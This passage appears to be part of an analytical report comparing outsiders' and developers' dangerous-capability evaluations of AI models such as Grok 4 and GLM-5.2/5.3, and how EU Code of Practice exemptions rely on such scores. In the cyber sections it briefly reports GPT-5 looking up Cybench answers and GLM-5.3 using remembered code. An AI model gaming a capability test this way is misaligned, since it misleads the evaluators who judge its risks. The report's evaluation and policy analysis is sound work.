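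The audit also showed that the skill was narrow. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 each found 14% of the repository's 27 flaws per scan, and every model missed the same 19. The models found the textbook version of the flaw, in code for downloading files, but missed the same mistake in less familiar places. The share of flaws that GLM-5.2 found across all its scans fell from 22% to 5.6% on a second type of flaw, which lets an attacker make a server send requests on their behalf.

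By August, the newer closed models Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna led the IDOR benchmark, according to Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost*. GLM-5.3 performed about as well as Opus 4.8, though it was unclear how much its results varied. xAI's Grok 4.6 performed about as well as Kimi K3 and Opus 4.7. The Grok result is an exception to the "None found" entry for outside cyber tests of Grok in the table of testers above, but it covers only the ability to notice one kind of missing check.

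## Did outside estimates hold up when developers published their own results?

Developers sometimes publish hazard results after outsiders have already had to estimate them. xAI did this for Grok 4 in 2025, and Z.ai did it for GLM-5.2 in 2026. The published results can be used to check the earlier estimates, although a developer's score is also just one measurement under particular settings. For GLM-5.3, Z.ai published first and outsiders tested the model afterwards, so the outside results can be used to check Z.ai's.

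### Grok 4's missing model card

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a system card. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, wrote eight days later that xAI had not answered Fortune's questions about whether a card existed. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the company had committed to disclosing its models' capabilities and being open about its risk assessments. Google and OpenAI had also released models before their system cards, but xAI had published no safety tests for earlier versions of Grok either.

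Some critics took the silence to mean that xAI had not tested for dangerous capabilities. Dan Hendrycks, a director of the non-profit Center for AI Safety who advises xAI, said the company had run such tests, but he gave no details of the results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at xAI's competitor Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless". He wondered which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results called for more safeguards.

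xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated 20 August, came six weeks after the release and answers some of these questions. It covers the versions of Grok 4 that customers were using by then and doesn't date the tests, so it can't confirm that xAI had these results in July. xAI removed the safeguards before measuring biology and cyber capability, and used only questions without images. On Cybench, the set of 40 hacking puzzles, the model had tools such as code execution but no guidance. The card gives neither a token budget nor the number of attempts, so readers can't tell how hard xAI tried to draw out the model's full ability.

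### What a reader could have worked out in July

The exercise below is retrospective, so anyone who tries it already knows the developers' published results and can pick comparison models that make the method look good.

In July, xAI claimed that Grok 4 led the field on general benchmarks, and even some critics of its safety record found this plausible. A reader could have estimated Grok 4's hazard scores by assuming it would do at least as well as other leading models. OpenAI's o3 had scored 43.8% in April on VCT, a virology troubleshooting test. In July, the Shanghai AI Laboratory reported scores of about 45% for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 on BioLP-Bench, which tests whether a model can find the error in a protocol. The table compares these estimates with xAI's scores for the API and the consumer web version.

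| Test | July estimate | Grok 4 API | Grok 4 web | Human experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BioLP-Bench | About 45% | 47% | 44% | 38.4% |
| VCT, text-only part | At least 44% | 60% | 71% | 22.1% (full test) |
| WMDP-Bio | 83% to 88% | 87% | 88% | 60.5% |
| WMDP, cyber questions | None | 79% | Not reported | Not given |
| Cybench | None | 43% | Not reported | Not given |

#### Biology

The estimate would have correctly put Grok 4 above the experts on both troubleshooting tests. On BioLP-Bench, it was also within about two points of xAI's figures, a difference that chance could produce even if xAI used all 800 cases.

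On VCT, the estimate was 16 points too low for the API and 27 points too low for the web version. This may be partly because o3's score came from the full test, which includes images. The experts' 22.1% also came from the full test, so xAI's comparison with experts isn't quite like for like, but the gap is nearly 40 points, so the model would still be ahead even if the comparison were off by a lot.

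xAI's own VCT scores for Grok 4 vary almost as much. It reported 60% and 71% in August 2025, then 55% when it published Grok 4.20's card in 2026. If the text-only part had about 100 questions, as a later release did, the 11-point difference between the API and the web version is only about 1.6 standard errors. It could be luck, or the web version may have had better tools. With 16 points between the developer's own figures, an outsider could hardly have been expected to hit the "right" one.

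The choice of comparison model mattered even more. DeepSeek R1-0528, another strong reasoning model at the time, scored 20.9% on BioLP-Bench in the Shanghai tests. A reader who had used it instead of o4-mini would have placed Grok 4 far below the experts. Grok 4's claimed lead over the field was a reason to compare it with the models that had the best hazard scores, but that reasoning is easier to trust now that Grok 4's score has been published.

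#### Cyber

The cyber half of the exercise is less certain because the most useful comparison is GPT-5, which OpenAI released a month after Grok 4. CAISI measured GPT-5 at 73.5% on Cybench. If that score is a fair guide to the cyber frontier in the summer of 2025, someone who assumed that a model at the general frontier was also at the cyber frontier would have overestimated Grok 4's score by about 30 points.

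With 40 tasks, the difference has a standard error of about 10 points, so it is unlikely to be due to luck. A more likely explanation is that the set-ups differed. CAISI and xAI probably used different scaffolds and budgets, and CAISI had found GPT-5 looking up a few Cybench answers. GPT-5 was also the newer model. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence that Grok 4's general scores overstated its hacking ability, though it does not suggest that they understated it.

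A knowledge score alone would have been little help in estimating how well Grok 4 could carry out a hacking task. The model answered 79% of WMDP's cyber questions correctly but solved only 43% of the Cybench puzzles, though the two percentages aren't on a common scale.

#### The decision that followed

xAI treated the two fields differently. It added filters against help with biological weapons because of the model's biology ability. For cyber it considered the model's refusal policy sufficient, because third-party testing had found Grok 4 less capable than a human professional at complete attacks. The card doesn't name the third party.

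A reader in July who thought that any frontier model needed extra precautions in both biology and cyber would have agreed with xAI about biology but been more cautious than xAI about cyber. Grok 4's general scores could not have revealed this difference, because they were the same for both fields. The card doesn't compare the scores with a danger threshold set in advance, so it is hard to tell how close the cyber decision was.

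### SaferAI's score for GLM-5.2

GLM-5.2 is a better test of outside estimates because SaferAI evaluated it before its developer, Z.ai, published a score. SaferAI measured 76.2% on 101 CyberGym tasks. Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.3* later listed GLM-5.2 at 77.2% on all 1,507 tasks.

The two scores are remarkably close, partly by luck. SaferAI's score has a standard error of about 4 points, so the true figure for its set-up could easily be anywhere from 67% to 83%. Even if both set-ups measured the same thing, the two scores would be within a point of each other only about one time in five. If SaferAI did not choose its tasks at random, they might also have been easier or harder than the rest.

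The budgets differed too. SaferAI's 76.2% came from its run with 50 million tokens per task, while Z.ai set no time limit. SaferAI's run with 2 million tokens would have underestimated Z.ai's figure by about 40 points. Before August, a reader could reasonably have preferred the result from the larger budget, but could not have known it would be so close to Z.ai's.

Precautions against cheating can also change a score. Z.ai removed all information from Git, which records a program's changes, and restricted which websites the model could reach. Tencent corrected its own CyberGym test of GLM-5.1 because its agents had originally received feedback from the patched version of the program, which helps show whether an input triggers the intended flaw. Tencent replaced that feedback with an internal reviewer, and its score of 84.0% (1,265 of 1,506 tasks solved) comes from the corrected test.

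Agreement between two testers doesn't rule out shared errors, such as crediting the model for fixes it remembered from training. It also doesn't mean that either tester reached the model's limit, since Tencent had already scored higher with its multi-agent system in July.

A reader could have made a cruder estimate from published scores. In June, LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark results, listed CyberGym scores of 68.7% for GLM-5.1, the best open-weight model on its leaderboard, and 81.8% for GPT-5.5, a leading closed model. A guess that GLM-5.2 fell between those scores would have been correct, but the range is 13 points wide, and the same guess would have been wrong for GLM-5.3.

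#### A second check, on building exploits

CAISI's assessment, completed in July, gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, and Z.ai reported 24.4% in August. The difference is more than three of CAISI's standard errors, but the two may have counted success differently. Z.ai put each of the 41 tasks through three "revisions" and credited the model with everything it achieved in any of them. Averaging the results instead would give a lower score. For example, a model that reached a marker in 30% of independent runs would reach it at least once in three runs 66% of the time.

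Outside estimates of models' rank held up better than estimates of their exact scores. CAISI put GLM-5.2 about 17 points behind Claude Opus 4.8 on ExploitBench, and the gap is about 16 points in Z.ai's table. In the same table, the two models are less than one point apart on CyberGym. An outsider with only CyberGym results would have agreed with Z.ai about that benchmark but missed a large difference in exploit skill.

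Some of this agreement may not be independent. Z.ai's table gives ExploitBench scores of 32.2% for Kimi K3 and 24.4% for GLM-5.2, which match when rounded the 32% and 24% that CAISI and the British institute had already found in their joint test. Z.ai describes in its notes how it ran the benchmark on GLM-5.3 but doesn't say where the other models' scores came from. It may have run those models itself or taken the figures from someone else.

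### A control case, GPT-5.5

Models with published developer results can show whether outside tests usually produce lower scores. The best check would compare a developer's VCT or Cybench score with an ordinary customer's, but pairs with comparable settings are hard to find. On CyberGym, which can serve as a substitute, SaferAI measured 88.1% for GPT-5.5 on its 101 tasks with the larger budget, higher than the 81.8% listed on LLM Stats.

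SaferAI's score was therefore about 6 points higher. This difference is 1.9 standard errors, so it may be chance, but the control gives no sign that SaferAI's method underestimates models when the budget is generous. SaferAI's smaller budget would have led to the opposite conclusion. The control also has a weakness, because LLM Stats is an aggregator and its short listing omits who ran the test and how.

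SaferAI's test and the published figures both put GPT-5.5 ahead of GLM-5.2, but the gap was 12 points in SaferAI's test and less than 5 points in the published figures (81.8% and 77.2%). SaferAI at least gave both models the same tasks and budgets, so its comparison is probably the fairer of the two, despite the small sample.

There is no similar control for biology. The closest is SecureBio's VCT results for GPT-6.2 Astra, which suggest that a customer could measure VCT performance fairly well despite the safeguards. They don't show whether a customer would get the same score as the developer.

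### Z.ai's claims for GLM-5.3

Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, above the scores it listed for Anthropic's Fable 5 (83.8%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (83.6%). On this basis, it called the model state of the art at discovering vulnerabilities. The 0.7-point lead over Fable 5 comes from a single run and has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so it could easily be chance. Epoch AI suspects that CyberGym is saturated, so the near tie is also weak evidence that the models are equally skilled.

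In Z.ai's own ExploitBench results, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, far below Fable 5's 78.0%. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* stresses this gap, but attributes the Anthropic scores to Mythos 5, while Z.ai's table lists Fable 5. Z.ai published this unflattering comparison as well as the flattering one, which counts in favour of its reporting.

Outsiders have not published an ExploitBench score for GLM-5.3 that is directly comparable to Z.ai's. CAISI's estimate of a four-month lag, which The Straits Times reported, is a rank. Anthropic counted only complete exploits, while Z.ai also gave credit for partial progress. But both kinds of result can be compared with Mythos Preview. On CAISI's scale, Z.ai's 54.4% is about 20 points below the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's counts of complete exploits, which Kumari reports,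 put GLM-5.3 about 23 points below Mythos Preview.

The two gaps agree more closely than we should expect from such imprecise data. Sampling error alone is about 36 points on Anthropic's figure, and the first gap combines scores from two different testers. Still, if Z.ai had greatly inflated its ExploitBench score, Anthropic should have found GLM-5.3 much further behind Mythos Preview than it did.

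Another of Z.ai's comparisons, on ExploitGym, was less fair to Kimi K3 because the time limit allowed GLM-5.3 to generate more tokens. GLM-5.3 built 105 exploits within the two-hour limit and Kimi K3 built 36. Z.ai converted the limit into tokens using each model's typical speed, 115 tokens per second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3. At those speeds, GLM-5.3 could generate about 828,000 tokens in two hours and Kimi K3 could generate 288,000.

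Kimi K3 built 70 exploits when given six hours, enough time to produce about 864,000 tokens, or roughly as many as GLM-5.3 could produce in two hours. GLM-5.3 built almost three times as many exploits as Kimi K3 with equal time, but only one and a half times as many with roughly equal tokens. Speed is useful to an attacker in a hurry, but the equal-token figure is better for outsiders who want to compare the models' skill.

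None of Z.ai's cyber benchmarks covers a whole attack on a network, so no one could have predicted from its figures how far GLM-5.3 would trail the leading closed models in Irregular's scenarios. That gap does not contradict Z.ai's scores, but it makes GLM-5.3 look less capable than the near tie on CyberGym does.

### How much the comparisons can support

Outside estimates of rank held up well when testers had run a hazard benchmark. SaferAI and CAISI put GLM-5.2 behind the same closed models as the published figures did, and the tests of GLM-5.3 broadly agreed with Z.ai's claims about exploits. The one estimate that probably failed, for Grok 4's cyber rank, relied on general scores. We would expect this if general scores are the weaker proxy, but a single failure in a retrospective exercise can't establish that they are.

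It is harder to judge how close the estimated scores were, because the size of the error depended mostly on the settings. SaferAI's result was one point from Z.ai's figure with one budget and about 40 points away with another. For Grok 4, the July estimate was right about how the model compared with experts in biology but far off on its VCT score. These comparisons also test only whether outsiders can predict a benchmark score. If the developer's benchmark is a poor measure of what someone could do in a laboratory or a real network, an accurate prediction of the score is a poor measure too.

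There are hardly any published thresholds to check outside estimates against. xAI's biology filters are the clearest example of a precaution that a reader could have anticipated. Axios reported that Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights, but neither that report nor the scores on the model's card included a capability level that would trigger a delay. Little in CAISI's July results for GLM-5.2 suggested that the next model would need a delay five weeks later.

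On a generous count, three outside estimates held up when developers later published their own figures: Grok 4's biology level relative to experts, and GLM-5.2's scores on CyberGym and ExploitBench. Even if such estimates failed half the time, three in a row would hold up one time in eight. Two of the three are for the same model, and the biology estimate is a reconstruction.

The developers in these cases aren't typical either, since they did eventually publish their own results. Z.ai published cyber results once they had become a selling point, and it still hasn't published any on hazardous biology. Nobody can check outside estimates this way for models whose developers have published no results, such as Mistral Large 4. The success of SaferAI's estimate for GLM-5.2 is only weak evidence that an estimate for Mistral's model would be as good.

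## Which decisions can an outside estimate support?

Outside tests are much better at supporting decisions that depend on a model having a capability than decisions that depend on it lacking one. Kimi K3 completed a 32-step simulated attack in one of ten runs, which was enough to show that it can. Ten failures would not have ruled out the capability, because the model might have succeeded with a better scaffold, a larger budget or a few more runs.

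### Why a success counts for more than a failure

A successful test can shift an estimate much more than a failed one, as a hypothetical example shows. A tester initially sees a 30% chance that a model can build a certain kind of exploit. If the model can do it, the test will detect the ability 60% of the time. If it can't, the test will still record a success 2% of the time, for example because the answer leaked. A success then multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by 0.60 / 0.02 = 30, while a failure multiplies them by 0.40 / 0.98 = 0.41. The tester's 30% rises to 93% after a success but falls only to 15% after a failure.

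Better elicitation makes a failed test much stronger evidence that a model lacks a capability. If the test would bring out the capability 95% of the time when the model has it, a failure lowers the probability that the model has it from 30% to about 2%. So a tester can build a good case that a model lacks a capability, but only by showing that the test would probably have found it.

Successes need checking too. If the test gave false successes 20% of the time, a success would raise the 30% estimate only to 56%. This is why it matters that GLM-5.3 used remembered code.

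One success also doesn't show how reliable a model is, and some thresholds depend on reliability. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, includes a sample cyber threshold. A model reaches it by succeeding half the time on hacking challenges that would take a median expert eight hours. A model that succeeded one time in ten would have some of the ability but fall well short of the threshold.

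### A low score and a threshold

Suppose a regulator wants extra precautions for any model that could solve 50% of a set of exploit tasks with strong elicitation. In a default run, model A solves 20% of the tasks and model B solves 30%. The tester thinks strong elicitation would add 50 to 200 points on CAISI's scale, where each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. All these numbers are invented.

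| Model | Default score | After a 50-point gain | After a 200-point gain | Gain needed to reach 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 20% | 25% | 44% | 241 points |
| B | 30% | 36% | 58% | 147 points |

A and B both have default scores below the threshold, but only A stays below it across the whole range. B might cross it, so its default score of 30% doesn't establish that B is below the threshold.

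Even the conclusion about A depends on the 200-point upper limit. SaferAI's larger token budget alone added about 300 points on CyberGym, and a gain of that size would take A to 58%. Sampling error also matters. If the test had 100 tasks, A's true default score could easily be 28%, and a 200-point gain would then take it to 55%.

### Preparation time for defenders

AISI proposes treating the cyber lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before similar capabilities become available without the same safeguards. A rough estimate of the lag is enough for this purpose. AISI cites advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to invest in basic security and AI-assisted defence, and that advice would still be sensible if the lag were a few months longer or shorter.

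Mythos Preview provides one check on AISI's estimated lag of four to seven months. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, so with that lag a downloadable equivalent would have appeared between early August and early November. Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights in late August, and GLM-5.3 nearly tied with Mythos Preview on complete exploits in Anthropic's test. The agreement may be partly luck, because AISI hadn't claimed that its estimate would apply to Mythos Preview.

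Defenders should probably plan for the short end of the range, since AISI's set-up probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly. The window also starts when the closed model comes out, so part of it has passed by the time anyone publishes the lag. A company that needed three months to update its systems and began when AISI's results appeared in July would have finished in October, after GLM-5.3's weights were available. Defenders without access to Mythos Preview had less opportunity to use the window.

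### Choosing which models to test more deeply

A regulator with limited staff could give every new model a cheap test and closely study only those that score above a cut-off. In the threshold example, if elicitation can add at most 200 points, the cut-off is 24%, because any model that scores higher might reach 50%. If the cheap test is weaker and elicitation can add up to 300 points, the cut-off falls to 15%, and the regulator has to study more models closely.

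General capability scores can also help decide which models to test, because a false alarm leads only to an extra round of testing. Grok 4.6's general score is too imprecise to estimate its exploit skill, but it is high enough to justify a proper cyber test. A buyer, such as a company that hosts open-weight models for its customers, could use the same approach to decide which models to test before offering them. AISI already does something similar when it selects models that might be the most capable open-weight models in cyber.

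*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) includes this kind of screening in a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced models on the European Union's market. Developers who sign its safety chapter commit to running light tests at set points in a model's lifecycle and to looking more closely if the results warrant it. The Code also lists further post-training among the changes that can require a new risk report. Such a rule would have covered GLM-5.3, which a regulator screening only by GPQA would have missed.

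METR's template goes further and uses benchmarks to presume danger. It notes that the developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think took precautions because those models might have reached a biological danger threshold. Under the template, a developer presumes that any model with similar scores on biology benchmarks has also reached the threshold, unless later evidence, such as a laboratory uplift study, indicates otherwise. If the presumption is wrong, the developer has taken unnecessary precautions, which is a much smaller mistake than releasing a dangerous model without them.

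### Excusing a model because it scores low

Excusing a model from scrutiny is the most demanding use of a low score. The Code partly allows this for a "similarly safe or safer" model. The developer must still assess the model before release, but needn't repeat parts of an earlier assessment that still apply. It must also justify using this rule to the AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees these models.

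Most of the requirements the developer can skip involve outside scrutiny. It doesn't have to bring in independent evaluators, publish a summary of its risk report, or give outsiders free access to the model for later research, including access to a version with fewer safeguards. If the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the developer can also skip the usual six-monthly updates.

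A developer can therefore follow the Code and still release an undocumented model. Mistral has signed the Code and may have done this with Mistral Large 4, which seems to have no public hazard results, but an outsider can't tell.

#### The reference model

The developer first needs a "safe reference model" for the risk in question. This must be a model that the developer put on the market before the Code was published, or one that has been through the full process, with its level of risk accepted and a report sent to the AI Office. The developer must also know enough about the reference model. Under the Code, developers are assumed to know enough about their own models, but about other models only if they have all the information they would need to assess them fully, including the parameters. Finally, there must be no other reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

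The date in the first condition allows a model with no published assessment to meet it. xAI released Grok 4 without a system card on 9 July 2025, one day before the Commission published the Code. If xAI put Grok 4 on the EU market on its release date, the model meets the first condition. xAI would still have to satisfy the other conditions.

#### The benchmarks and the margin

The new model's scores on relevant "light-weight benchmarks" must be "all lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" those of the reference model, though the developer may disregard minor capability gains that don't materially increase the risk. The developer must also not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm, or know of any difference between the models that would materially increase the risk. It has to add a "sufficiently wide safety margin" to allow for measurement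 error and missing information. The Code gives no number for either margin.

Even "light-weight" benchmarks require more than a default run. They must be at least state of the art, and the developer must run them to the Code's evaluation standards, which require elicitation to match what relevant attackers could manage. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares reports from eight developers, including xAI, DeepSeek and Z.ai, with that elicitation standard. It records practices such as flexible token limits in cyber tests.

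Copies of the Code differ on what the benchmarks must measure. The PDF that Samwald and colleagues wrote requires only "relevant" benchmarks, while the web version in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires tests of both general and risk-specific capabilities. The difference matters because general tests alone would let some very capable models through.

### Would the rule have caught the known cases?

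If GLM-5.2 had qualified as a safe reference model, Mythos Preview would have looked similarly safe on two saturated tests, GPQA and SMT 2025, even though it is far better at building exploits.

A cyber benchmark doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Claude Opus 4.8 nearly ties with GLM-5.2 on CyberGym but has a large lead on ExploitBench, so a developer who used only CyberGym could have excused Opus 4.8. The requirement that all scores be no higher helps only if at least one test is hard enough to separate the models.

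The rule does better on GLM-5.3, which would have failed on both CyberGym and ExploitBench with GLM-5.2 as the reference. Z.ai also knew that it had trained the model on cyber tasks, which is the kind of difference a developer has to consider, but an outsider might not have known this. Because the condition refers to *known* differences, someone who knows very little about a model could meet it too easily unless they add a wide safety margin for their ignorance.

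The rule is also hard to apply when two models are close. Suppose each solves half the tasks on a benchmark. To be 95% confident that the new model is no more than two points better, a tester who saw equal scores would need *n* tasks per model, where

1.645 × √(0.5 / *n*) = 0.02.

This requires about 3,400 tasks, more than twice as many as CyberGym has. Giving both models the same tasks would reduce the number needed, because models tend to fail on the same ones. But on a 40-task test like Cybench, a "negligible" margin is far smaller than the noise.

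### Is the comparison proportionate?

The case for the rule is strongest for models that are clearly behind the frontier. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting say they assumed only 5 to 15 developers would have these duties. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model belongs in the strictest category if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The chairs cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass that threshold within a few years, and most of those models won't be at the frontier.

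Full outside testing of every such model would take up the time of scarce experts. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, and there is a provision for developers who search for a qualified outside evaluator and can't find one. If a model is much less capable than one whose risks a developer has already studied and accepted, those experts could probably do more good elsewhere.

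Critics of this approach can reply that a model that is behind on a benchmark may still be hazardous. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a set of research priorities from more than 100 conference participants, notes that research benchmarks don't capture the complexities of the real world. It calls for better measurement, partly because that would reduce the need for large safety margins. Until tests improve, the margin should be wide, which would leave fewer models eligible for the exemption.

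A weaker model can also be the more dangerous one to release. GLM-5.2 is far behind Mythos Preview at building exploits, but anyone can download it, while Anthropic controls who uses Mythos Preview. The Code partly addresses this by requiring the developer to compare safeguards as well as scores.

The proportionality argument seems right for a model like A in the threshold example, if the tester used hard tests of the hazard itself and had good reason for the upper limit on elicitation gains. It doesn't work for B, or for a model with only general scores. Most outside estimates of undocumented models are more like B's, so they are a poor basis for an exemption.

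For many of these models, the question is partly theoretical. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon and Mistral as signatories and notes that xAI signed only the safety chapter. Z.ai, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba aren't on the list. Developers who don't sign must show by other means that they comply with the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission could start enforcing the rules on 2 August 2026, but models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

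### Why a cyber result can't excuse a model in biology

AISI warns against using its cyber results to judge other capabilities. This is consistent with the Code's rule, under which a model qualifies as similarly safe for one risk at a time. So although several testers agree on GLM-5.2's cyber rank, that rank doesn't justify skipping a biology test.

Another exemption in the Code is easier to misapply. Developers don't have to meet its security commitments for a model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one open-weight model, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing a model when a better one is free to download. But Samwald and colleagues name no benchmarks for this comparison, and a model can be worse than GLM-5.3 at hacking and better at biology. A developer who wanted to rely on GLM-5.3 for the exemption would need to compare its own model with GLM-5.3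 in both fields, and Z.ai has published no hazardous biology results for GLM-5.3.
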